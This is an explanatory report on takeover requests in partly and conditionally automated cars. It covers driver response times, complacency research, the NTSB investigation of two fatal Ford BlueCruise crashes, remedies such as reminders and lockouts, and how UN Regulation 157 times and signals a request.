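A driver's attention can also take longer than 10 seconds to recover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Pipkorn and others, in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 460 metres in that time.

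Asking drivers whether they are ready may not solve this, because a spoken "Ready to drive", as used at Loughborough, mainly records how confident the driver feels. Psychologists at Macquarie University report that people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness, and were slower to recognise hazards than people who were driving (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

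Researchers have no agreed way to score the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators. A common one is the minimum time to collision, which is the fewest seconds the car was from hitting something, assuming that speeds and paths stayed the same. A larger value seems safer, but Radlmayr and colleagues noted that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. All 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed gave takeover times, but nine gave a time to collision and only eight gave a crash rate.

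### Who and what the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car, and simulators can distort the results in either direction. People may respond more slowly in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt. A partly on-road study by Eriksson and colleagues, cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, found faster responses than in simulators. Simple experiments may instead make taking over look too easy. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do.

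Takeover times in manufacturers' records are shorter still. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' data on 1,143 takeovers. These records probably come mostly from test drivers, so they have the same weakness as Google's.

Volunteers in experiments also differ from customers. Many simulator studies recruit whoever is easy to find, and nearly all begin with a practice drive. Participants know that the researchers are interested in what happens when the automation stops. In the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals, responded about half a second faster. A session of an hour or two also can't capture complacency that builds up over months of use.

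Sleep is a much bigger gap. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their analysis because many studies hadn't recorded it. Their nearest figure is the 1.19-second delay for drivers with closed eyes, which rests on very few studies. Closed eyes are a poor substitute for sleep because a resting driver can hear a chime immediately, while a sleeping driver has to wake up first and may be groggy for some time afterwards. A designer who added 1.19 seconds to the time budget would also assume that every sleeper wakes.

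Drivers who stay awake can also become less able to respond. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can result from long, monotonous monitoring. Either can make it harder for a driver to work out what the traffic is doing. A car that detects only closed eyes would miss some of these drivers.

Zhang and colleagues mention a sleeping driver as an example of a response slower than all but one in 100,000 (beyond the 99.999th percentile). They didn't measure how often drivers fall asleep. Drivers with nothing to do on a quiet motorway may well fall asleep more often than one time in 100,000.

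Researchers have also begun to examine another gap, the effect of medical history. OrthoAtlanta's *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says* describes a simulator experiment that compared how well two groups anticipated hazards: 17 ice hockey players with a history of concussions or head impacts, and 17 people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. Binghamton University, where the researchers work, says the simulated car was at Level 3 and drivers were expected to take over in places such as construction zones. Groups of 17 are too small to establish how often either kind of driver would fail to take over.

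Average takeover times also leave out failures. When a participant in one of the 129 studies did not react at all, the reported mean excluded that person. In experiments with an obstacle ahead, researchers also could not observe response times longer than the time to collision. If the car hits the obstacle after 7 seconds, a person who would have responded after 12 seconds has no response time to record. The published mean therefore describes only the people who responded in time, and designers need to ask how many did not.

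### A model with two groups

A simple model shows why this matters by separating cases where the person eventually responds, after a delay that varies, from cases where the person never responds. The numbers are illustrative, and no study cited here measured them.

Suppose that nobody responds to 1% of requests, and that takeover times for the other 99% follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The logarithms of these times follow a bell curve, so the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 averages better than a bell curve did, though individual times may follow a different pattern.

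The probability that nobody has taken over by time *t* is:

non-response(*t*) = 1% + 99% × P(*T* > *t*)

Here *T* is the takeover time of someone who does respond. To find the share of these people who take more than 10 seconds, the first step is to convert the mean and standard deviation into the two parameters of the lognormal curve:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.987

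The logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, which lies about 2.78 standard deviations above μ. Only about 0.27% of a bell curve lies further out than that. The result for a 10-second budget is therefore:

1% + 99% × 0.27% ≈ 1.3%

The same calculation for other budgets gives these results for 10,000 requests:

| Time budget | Response comes too late | Response never comes | Total non-response |
|---|---|---|---|
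| 5 s | 929 | 100 | 10.3% |
| 7 s | 210 | 100 | 3.1% |
| 10 s | 27 | 100 | 1.3% |
| 15 s | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 20 s | Fewer than 1 | 100 | 1.0% |

Increasing the time budget from 5 to 10 seconds prevents about 900 failures. Increasing it from 10 to 20 seconds prevents only about 27 more, and at 110 km/h the system would have to detect its limit another 306 metres ahead. No time budget in the table reduces the 100 cases in which nobody ever responds. Those cases may involve different people each time, since a driver who responds promptly on one trip may be asleep on another.

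The model also shows that the average takeover time reveals little about how many drivers fail to take over in time. In a large experiment where the car reaches an obstacle after 7 seconds, about 3.1% of drivers would fail. The average for successful takeovers alone would be about 2.9 seconds, close to the 3-second mean for everyone who eventually responds.

The result depends heavily on how much takeover times vary. If the mean stays at 3 seconds but the standard deviation doubles from 1.5 to 3, non-response rises to about 4.1% at 10 seconds and 1.3% at 20. Extra time then helps much more, because many more of the failures at 10 seconds are late responses. Longer budgets may also make people slower, but this barely changes the result. If a 20-second budget adds 1.35 seconds to the mean, the average effect that Zhang and colleagues found for longer budgets, and the standard deviation grows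 in proportion from 1.5 seconds, only about 3 drivers in 10,000 would respond too late.

The model is optimistic because it counts any first input as a success, even if the driver swerves into an occupied lane after 4 seconds. If 2% of timely responses were bad enough to count as failures, total non-response at 10 seconds would rise from 1.3% to about 3.2%.

The least certain number is the 1% of requests that nobody ever answers. If it were 0.1%, extending the budget from 10 to 20 seconds would cut total non-response from about 0.37% to 0.10%, a reduction of nearly three-quarters. If it were 5%, the same extension would only cut the total from about 5.3% to 5.0%. A designer who doesn't know how often people never respond can't tell whether the extra 10 seconds would prevent most failures or hardly any.

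## Allowing for the attention that people lose under automation

The share of takeover requests that nobody answers depends partly on how well the automation works the rest of the time. People who rarely see a system fail have little reason to check it, and while it drives they lose track of the traffic and lose some of their driving skill. A designer who measures responses on someone's first day with a car will therefore probably overestimate how ready that person will be a year later.

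### Why people check reliable systems less

Suppose a car needs correcting once in every 10 hours of automated driving. A driver who checks the road every five seconds makes 7,200 checks for each correction. If engineers make the car 100 times more reliable, that number rises to 720,000, and someone who uses the system for an hour a day will go nearly three years between corrections. Each check takes a little effort and a phone is more interesting, so drivers check less.

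This loss of attention can cancel the gain in reliability, because safety depends on the failures that nobody corrects:

uncorrected failures = automation failures × share that the driver misses

If the driver of the less reliable car misses one failure in 1,000 and the driver of the improved car misses one in 10, both cars have one uncorrected failure every 10,000 hours. These numbers are illustrative, and better automation may well reduce uncorrected failures in practice. But a designer can't estimate that reduction by multiplying the improved car's failure rate by the miss rate of the less reliable car's driver.

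The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem, mainly in process plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a task because they consider operators unreliable, then leave the operators whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails, but even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without use, and someone who has not been controlling the process must work out what it is doing before they can act. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

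Drivers may also feel less responsible for a car that steers itself. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) raises this possibility for Level 2 cars.

### What laboratory experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency directly in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simplified cockpit simulation tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to catch any fault that the system missed.

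Some volunteers used automation that was equally reliable throughout, while others used automation that alternated between high and low reliability. Those with consistent automation caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied. When watching the gauges was the only job, people caught nearly all the missed faults.

People apparently learn to look elsewhere when automation behaves consistently, provided they have something else to do. A Level 3 user is allowed to do something else, and a Level 2 driver usually has a phone within reach. The experiment may understate the problem in cars. Even its more reliable system missed one fault in eight, so volunteers were often reminded that they were needed, whereas a driver may go for months without a reminder.

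*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when the automation chose or carried out actions instead of only giving people information, as it does in any car that steers itself.

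People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two experiments with short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds of video to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older participants needed about 0.45 seconds. In the other experiment, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver who glances up from a screen on an empty motorway is closer to the situation in the second experiment.

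Drivers in simulators show a similar loss of attention. In a 2009 study summarised in *Buzz Buzz* (2026), Merat and Jamson found that drivers responded to critical events much later with automation on than when driving manually, even if they heard a takeover request.

### What drivers do on real roads

Drivers may fail to respond to a hazard even when their eyes are on the road. In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues asked 76 people to supervise a highly reliable automated car, which eventually failed to react to a stationary car or a bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal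 with the object.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 reported Tesla crashes for an investigation into Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. It set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

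NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver in 109 crashes. That time was at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes and more than 10 seconds in 19. A car travels about 153 metres in 5 seconds at 110 km/h. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design before a recall in December 2023 had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged.

Crash records leave out every time a driver intervened successfully, so they can't show how often supervision fails. People driving manually also hit obstacles in plain view. But these figures suggest that a longer time budget has limited value for someone who isn't looking, since many of the drivers already had several seconds to act.

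The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied ordinary use of partial automation. In one month-long study, 29 volunteers drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. They were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using it than when driving without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. Some drivers became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start.

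Drivers may pay less attention as automation improves. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more unrelated activities with a carmaker's newer systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older ones. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who felt comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the make, so drivers' expectations evidently depend on more than a system's SAE level.

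People paid to supervise automation can also lose attention. Google's test drivers reacted quickly, but *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona as an example of a driver failing to stay attentive.

Many drivers still intervene in time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was following another car or staying in lane, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the automation switched off.

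The danger often kept growing after these interventions. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. At 110 km/h, a car travels 37 metres in that time.

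Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a car that is already closing on another needs time to slow down. Recordings of takeovers also cannot show how often drivers fail to take over. Wang and Zhou relied on cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driving system that can control a car or record its factory system, so their volunteers were probably more interested in automation than most motorists. Even so, designers should not assume that the danger ends when the automation switches off.

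### The two fatal BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that drivers can use hands-free on mapped motorways. A camera checks where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two crashes eight days apart killed three people when Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. In each crash, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the first Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane, and investigators could not determine why. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds. Another driver reached the Honda first and changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford then hit it from behind, killing the Honda's driver.

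The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The monitoring system had warned him for looking away 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB reconstructed where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
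| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, yet the monitoring system classified him as attentive. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Over the last 30 seconds, he had looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so unfamiliarity does not explain his behaviour. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

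**Philadelphia, 3 March 2024.** At 3:16 a.m., the second Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and crashed into the barriers. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

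The Ford's driver had been drinking. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08, and a blood test also detected cannabis. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded that she was looking through the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. When investigators recreated her position with another driver, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

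At her speed, she would have had about 5 seconds of clear view, compared with nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. The swerving car may have blocked part of that view, but investigators could not tell how much because Ford's recorder saved only the last two seconds before the crash.

The cars offered little protection against these lapses. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow for vehicles that its sensors had never detected as moving, partly to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of that type to reliably recognise a stationary vehicle in such conditions. In Philadelphia, the car detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. Because the systems failed to detect the stationary vehicles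 in time, the drivers got no useful request to take over.

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, which it said stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise. The system's failure to detect the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its own driver's intoxication. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, overreliance and misuse of the system. The driver's speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let people use BlueCruise so far above the speed limit.

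The evidence of complacency is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. Investigators never interviewed the Philadelphia driver and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. Someone who had drunk that much and was using a phone might have hit the Elantra even without automation.

The board asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and warns drivers early enough to limit how long they look away. It asked Ford to make the same improvements, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and limit speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers involved.

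Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from investigators. A manufacturer that finds out this way can't reliably count how often its customers fail to respond. The board therefore also asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification and better recording of what the automation was doing.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to ArcaMax, a news site. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. But police in San Antonio found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated, and a system can work as designed and still leave a distracted driver as the only protection. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said both crashes would still have happened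 with the updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

### Whether an automatic stop makes people ignore requests

An automatic stop may give people a reason not to respond. Someone who trusts the car to stop safely might finish reading a chapter before taking over, or go to sleep. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, meaning that people change their behaviour in response to a safety measure, which may offset some of its benefit.

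To test this directly, researchers would give two groups the same Level 3 car for several months, tell only one group that the car will stop by itself, and count the requests that each group fails to answer. They would probably have to use a simulator, since the other group would need to believe that they had no backup. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so any answer rests on indirect evidence.

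Some Level 2 cars already slow down when drivers ignore warnings. BlueCruise brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop if the driver keeps looking away. In San Antonio, the driver looked back at the road after each warning, before the car reached that stage. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes as back on the road three seconds after a warning.

In the other study by IIHS and its partners, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot spent a month driving a car that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel, then gave stronger warnings and eventually slowed down if they did not respond. They drove more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 16 warnings escalated until the car locked the driver out of the system, Quartz reported. Drivers usually responded by nudging the wheel, after about three seconds on average, according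 to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024).

These drivers answered the warnings, even though the car would eventually have slowed down if they hadn't. They may have done so because they would have lost the use of Autopilot otherwise. Nudging the wheel is also far easier than putting down a book and driving, so the study is weaker evidence of how people respond to real takeover requests. A Level 3 user who wants to keep reading may be more willing to let the car stop.

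People also become complacent when nothing will rescue them. Nobody corrected the faults that volunteers missed in the 1993 cockpit experiment, and drivers in the test-track study hit objects that they could see. This weakens the case for leaving out an automatic stop in order to keep people alert, because their attention fades anyway and the car then has no fallback.

A designer can calculate how much behavioural adaptation would cancel the benefit. The stop reduces crashes as long as:

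non-response with the stop × crash risk of a stop < non-response without it × crash risk without a stop

Suppose that, without an automatic stop, 1.3% of requests go unanswered, as in the earlier two-group model, and half of those cases end in a crash. If only 2% of automatic stops end in a crash, non-response would have to rise to 32.5% to cancel the benefit. If 25% of them do, perhaps because the car stops in an unlit traffic lane, a rise to 2.6% would be enough. The crash risks are invented, but the example shows that behavioural adaptation matters most where the stop itself is dangerous.

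The calculation leaves out hazards that the car does not detect. In a Level 2 car, the driver's attention is the only protection against those hazards, and drivers may watch the road less if they know the car can stop itself. Adding an automatic stop therefore doesn't make it safe for the driver to look away, and the manufacturer should avoid implying that it does.

On the available evidence, fear that drivers will become complacent is a poor reason to omit the automatic stop. It is a better reason to inconvenience drivers who don't answer a request, for example by disabling the automation for the rest of the journey. This penalty should begin only after the car has reached safety. The stop itself should be as safe as possible, because making it harsher to discourage reliance on it would also make it harsher for someone who had fainted.

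### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reminders | Warnings that escalated fell by 64% from the first week to the fourth | Initial reminders rose by 26%, and a driver can respond without paying attention |
| Lockouts | 16 in more than 12,000 miles | The study did not separate their effect from that of reminders |
| Practice requests | The second takeover was about 1 second faster than the first | Nobody in these studies measured whether the benefit lasts for months |
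| Shared steering | Drivers became more engaged | It works only while drivers keep their hands on the wheel |

The Tesla study's figures can easily make reminders look more effective than they are. Drivers learned when the next reminder would come and how to stop it escalating, and IIHS found that some used this to continue distracting activities. About half the warnings appeared while the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. According to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure drivers actually become more attentive.

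A reminder therefore has to require something close to the attention the designer wants. Checking the driver's eyes is better than checking for a nudge of the steering wheel, though the camera check failed with both BlueCruise drivers. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating body, rewards systems that warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The San Antonio driver exceeded that total, so such a system might have warned him earlier. But the test-track results suggest that some drivers will look at a hazard and still wait for the car to act.

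Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to respond. About one in 240 warnings (16 of 3,858) led to a lockout, which may mean that the threat worked or, equally, that drivers could avoid a lockout with very little effort. Isolating the threat's effect would require two groups of drivers who received identical reminders, with only one group facing lockouts.

Practice requests could keep takeovers familiar. The system would ask the user to drive for a few minutes on an easy stretch of road. Zhang and colleagues' research supports this, as they found that people's second takeovers were one second faster than their first. A 1996 laboratory study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy also supports it, because people detected more automation failures after they had briefly done the job themselves. But many drivers in the five-day commuting study still looked down for the pedals despite practice. Each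 practice handover also carries some risk, and too many might teach people that requests don't matter.

Shared steering keeps drivers involved by letting them adjust the car's path without switching the system off. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering made the car's position in its lane less precise but improved driver engagement. It suits a driver who is supervising the system, but would defeat the purpose of a Level 3 car, where the user is allowed to read.

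None of these measures has much effect on someone who is asleep. In October 2026, a 22-year-old told California police that he was asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving on when his car hit a parked patrol car, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. The crash seriously injured two officers inside the patrol car. Police were still investigating, and the driver's account does not establish what warnings the car gave.

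## Asking for a takeover and confirming that it has happened

A sleeping driver can't answer a takeover request, so a Level 3 car needs to check whether the driver is fit to respond before it has to issue one. It must then issue the request early enough, get the attention of a driver who may be reading, and keep driving until the driver has control. United Nations Regulation 157 has rules for each step.

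| Step | Paragraph | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the driver is there | 6.1.2 | Request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than 1 second or unbuckles the belt |
| Check that the driver is available | 6.1.3.1 | Look for two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds; without them, warn at once and request a takeover within 15 seconds |
| Time the request | 5.4.2.1 to 5.4.2.3 | Ask early enough to stop before a known event, and immediately after detecting an unexpected event or a failure |
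| Escalate | 5.4.3.2 and 6.4.1 | Strengthen the signal within 4 seconds and add one that the driver can feel |
| Begin to stop | 5.4.4.1 | Wait at least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure |
| Release control | 6.2.4 and 6.2.5 | Switch off only in response to certain driver actions |

These rules come from the version that took effect in January 2023. Four supplements have amended it since, the fourth in force from 11 January 2026, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). The amendment summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to the rules in the table. The fourth supplement restricts automated lane changes and rewords the rule on the system's status after the engine starts. A proposed fifth would exempt systems approved under the new UN regulation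 on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists further drafts for a vote in March 2027.

### Checking availability before asking

Under United Nations rules, the driver can switch the system on only when they are in the seat, belted and available to take over. That may no longer be true an hour later, so the car has to keep checking with several sensors, each of which has blind spots.

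| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Seat sensor | Someone is in the driver's seat | Whether they are awake |
| Belt buckle | The belt is fastened | Whether the person is awake or able to drive |
| Eyelids | Normal blinking, or long closures that suggest sleep | Whether someone with open eyes is alert, or someone with closed eyes is only resting |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Whether the person has understood what is there |
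| Head and body movement | The person is moving | Whether the movement is conscious |
| Steering, pedals and buttons | Someone has touched a control | Whether they meant to |

Gaze is less useful at this stage than at Level 2, because a Level 3 user is allowed to look away. Gaze becomes important once the user starts to take over.

The regulation's examples of signs of availability are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and an input to a control that only the driver uses. Two signs must each have indicated within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs can therefore count as available for another 30 seconds. The warning can then last 15 seconds, and the takeover request must run for at least 10 more before the car begins to stop:

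30 s + 15 s + 10 s = 55 s

At 110 km/h, the car would cover about 1.7 km in that time. It can still drive itself, so the delay does no harm on a clear road. But if it meets roadworks during the first 30 seconds, it will issue a takeover request to a sleeping driver whom it still classifies as available. The regulation lets a manufacturer classify the driver as unavailable sooner, and a car that detects long eye closures should do so.

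Requiring two signs reduces the chance that a sleeper passes the check. Suppose each sign wrongly suggests that a sleeping driver is available in 10% of half-minute checks. If the errors are independent, both signs are wrong in only 1% of checks:

10% × 10% = 1%

Assuming independence is optimistic, because one camera may supply both the blinking and the eye-closure signals, and anything that interferes with the camera can affect both. The error rate would then be between 1% and 10%.

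A manufacturer could instead monitor four signs and accept any two. This would bother alert drivers less often, because the car could miss two signs and still detect the two it needs. But a sleeping driver could also pass in more ways. With the same 10% error rate and independent errors, at least two of the four signs would be wrong in about 5% of checks.

A car can also warn drivers unnecessarily when they are alert. If it requires two signs of alertness every half minute and misses each one 0.5% of the time, about 1% of checks will fail. That is 1.2 false warnings an hour, which might be enough to teach people to dismiss them without thinking.

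These error rates are invented. For comparison, the simpler monitor in the Tesla study reminded drivers who already had a hand on the wheel roughly once every six miles. The BlueCruise monitors made the opposite error before both crashes. Neither result gives an error rate for a Level 3 monitor, for which recognising sleep matters more than recognising distraction.

United Nations Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to justify, with documented evidence, the signs it uses to judge whether a driver is available. The manufacturer must also demonstrate the monitor to the organisation that tests the car for approval, but the availability rules set no maximum error rate. The evidence should include tests on people who have actually fallen asleep, because volunteers who shut their eyes on request may be easier or harder to detect.

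The regulation treats the driver as unavailable when the monitoring result is uncertain or when the car can track fewer than two signs of availability, perhaps because the camera has lost sight of the driver's face. The car then gives a distinctive warning until the driver responds appropriately, and issues a takeover request if the warning has lasted 15 seconds.

This is a sensible default because an alert driver loses only a moment to a false alarm, and the car is usually not close to a hazard when it issues the request. But the manufacturer decides what counts as an appropriate response. If a twitch of the wheel is enough, people may learn to give one while half asleep, much as some of the Tesla drivers learned to dismiss reminders. Requiring the driver to press a button named on the screen would be a better test.

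A takeover request prompted by the monitor also goes to someone unusually unlikely to respond, so a designer who estimates that 1% of ordinary requests go unanswered shouldn't apply that figure here. The 10-second wait is a minimum, so the car can keep driving for longer to reach a better place to stop if the road ahead is clear.

### Working backwards from the hazard

The designer times the request by working backward from the hazard, first reserving enough road for the car to stop by itself. Only the road before that stretch is available to the driver. If the designer allots the driver's time first, the car may have too little road left to stop when nobody responds.

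Suppose the example car is travelling at 110 km/h in the lane next to the hard shoulder, and its map shows roadworks ahead. The designer wants it to be able to stop on the shoulder 50 metres before the first cone. Braking at 3 m/s² is gentler than the regulation's normal ceiling of 4 m/s² and leaves some margin for a wet road:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

30.56² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 156 metres

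The car also needs time to reach the shoulder. Under United Nations rules, it normally can't start a lane change until 3 seconds into the stopping manoeuvre, and then it has to indicate and move across. The designer allows 10 seconds for all of this, assuming the car holds its speed. Because some participants in the UK simulator trials took more than 10 seconds to take over, the designer gives the driver 15 seconds.

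| Working back from the first cone | Time | Distance | Total distance from the cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in front of the cones | – | 50 m | 50 m |
| Braking to a stop | 10.2 s | 156 m | 206 m |
| Moving to the shoulder | 10 s | 306 m | 511 m |
| Driver's time to take over | 15 s | 458 m | 970 m |

The car must therefore request a takeover 970 metres before the cones, and begin its stopping manoeuvre at 511 metres if nobody has taken over. The whole sequence takes about 35 seconds. A car in the middle lane would need a second lane change and so an earlier request.

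Suppose the car receives traffic data about the roadworks when it is only 700 metres away. It still needs 511 metres to stop on its own, which leaves the driver 189 metres, or 6.2 seconds. That is less than the 10 seconds the regulation normally requires, so the car has to gain more time.

The car can give the driver more time by slowing down, which the regulation allows during a takeover request. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to 80 km/h, it needs only about 354 metres to move to the shoulder and stop. The driver then has 14.8 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre must begin, more than twice as long as before. The slower speed also gives the driver more time to choose a gap after taking over. Traffic behind has to slow down too, so slowing gradually works better than braking suddenly.

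Slowing down is not enough if only the car's own sensors can detect the hazard. At 110 km/h, the regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 110 metres, which the car covers in 3.6 seconds. To stop within that distance at 5 m/s², the car must start braking after about half a second. It would then stop roughly 3 seconds before the 10-second minimum for the takeover request had passed.

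For this case, the regulation allows the car to stop during the request if an obstacle blocks its path. A request made this late may help the driver continue the journey, but the designer can't count on it to prevent a crash.

Under the regulation, a car should not start an ordinary lane change if it detects that it will need to request a takeover before the lane change is complete. It must also request a takeover immediately after any failure that stops it from meeting the rules. If the failure is severe, the car may begin to stop without waiting 10 seconds. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe.

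### Designing the signal

A driver who is reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard, so the regulation requires the request to combine a visual signal with a sound, a signal the driver can feel, or both. The sound is probably worth including, because it saved 1.41 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, and a car at 110 km/h travels about 43 metres in that time.

The signal must become stronger within 4 seconds and stay that way until the request ends. It must then also include something the driver can feel, unless the car has already stopped. Under the United Nations text, the manufacturer chooses what that is. A driver who is holding a book will feel a vibrating seat or a tug on the belt, but not a vibrating steering wheel. The belt is a good choice because the system already requires the driver to wear it.

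Everyone in the car feels a short jolt of the brakes, which also slows the car slightly but may surprise the driver behind. The regulation allows brief braking above 4 m/s² as a warning during the stopping manoeuvre. It also allows a warning that begins below 20 km/h to bring the car to a standstill.

Stronger signals may get drivers to react but do little to help them understand the situation, as some of the Dutch driving assessors found. Regulation 157 requires a picture of hands and a steering wheel, which shows the driver what to do, and permits explanatory text. With a few words such as "lane closed ahead", the driver would also know what to look for.

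The 4-second rule leaves little time for a gentle request. In the worked example, the driver has 15 seconds, and the car would spend at least 11 of them giving the stronger signal. For a motorway exit known from the start of the journey, the designer can have the car give a calm notice a minute or two before the formal request. The driver can then put things away without an alarm sounding. But some drivers may treat the notice as permission to carry on with what they're doing, so the designer shouldn't shorten the formal request.

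Suspending the car's own screens removes one reason for the driver to delay. It also gives carmakers a safety reason to offer films on a built-in screen. A driver watching that screen has no phone or tablet to put down, and Zhang and colleagues found that holding one was among the largest causes of delay. A handheld phone keeps playing after the request unless it is connected to the car and the carmaker has designed the car to pause it.

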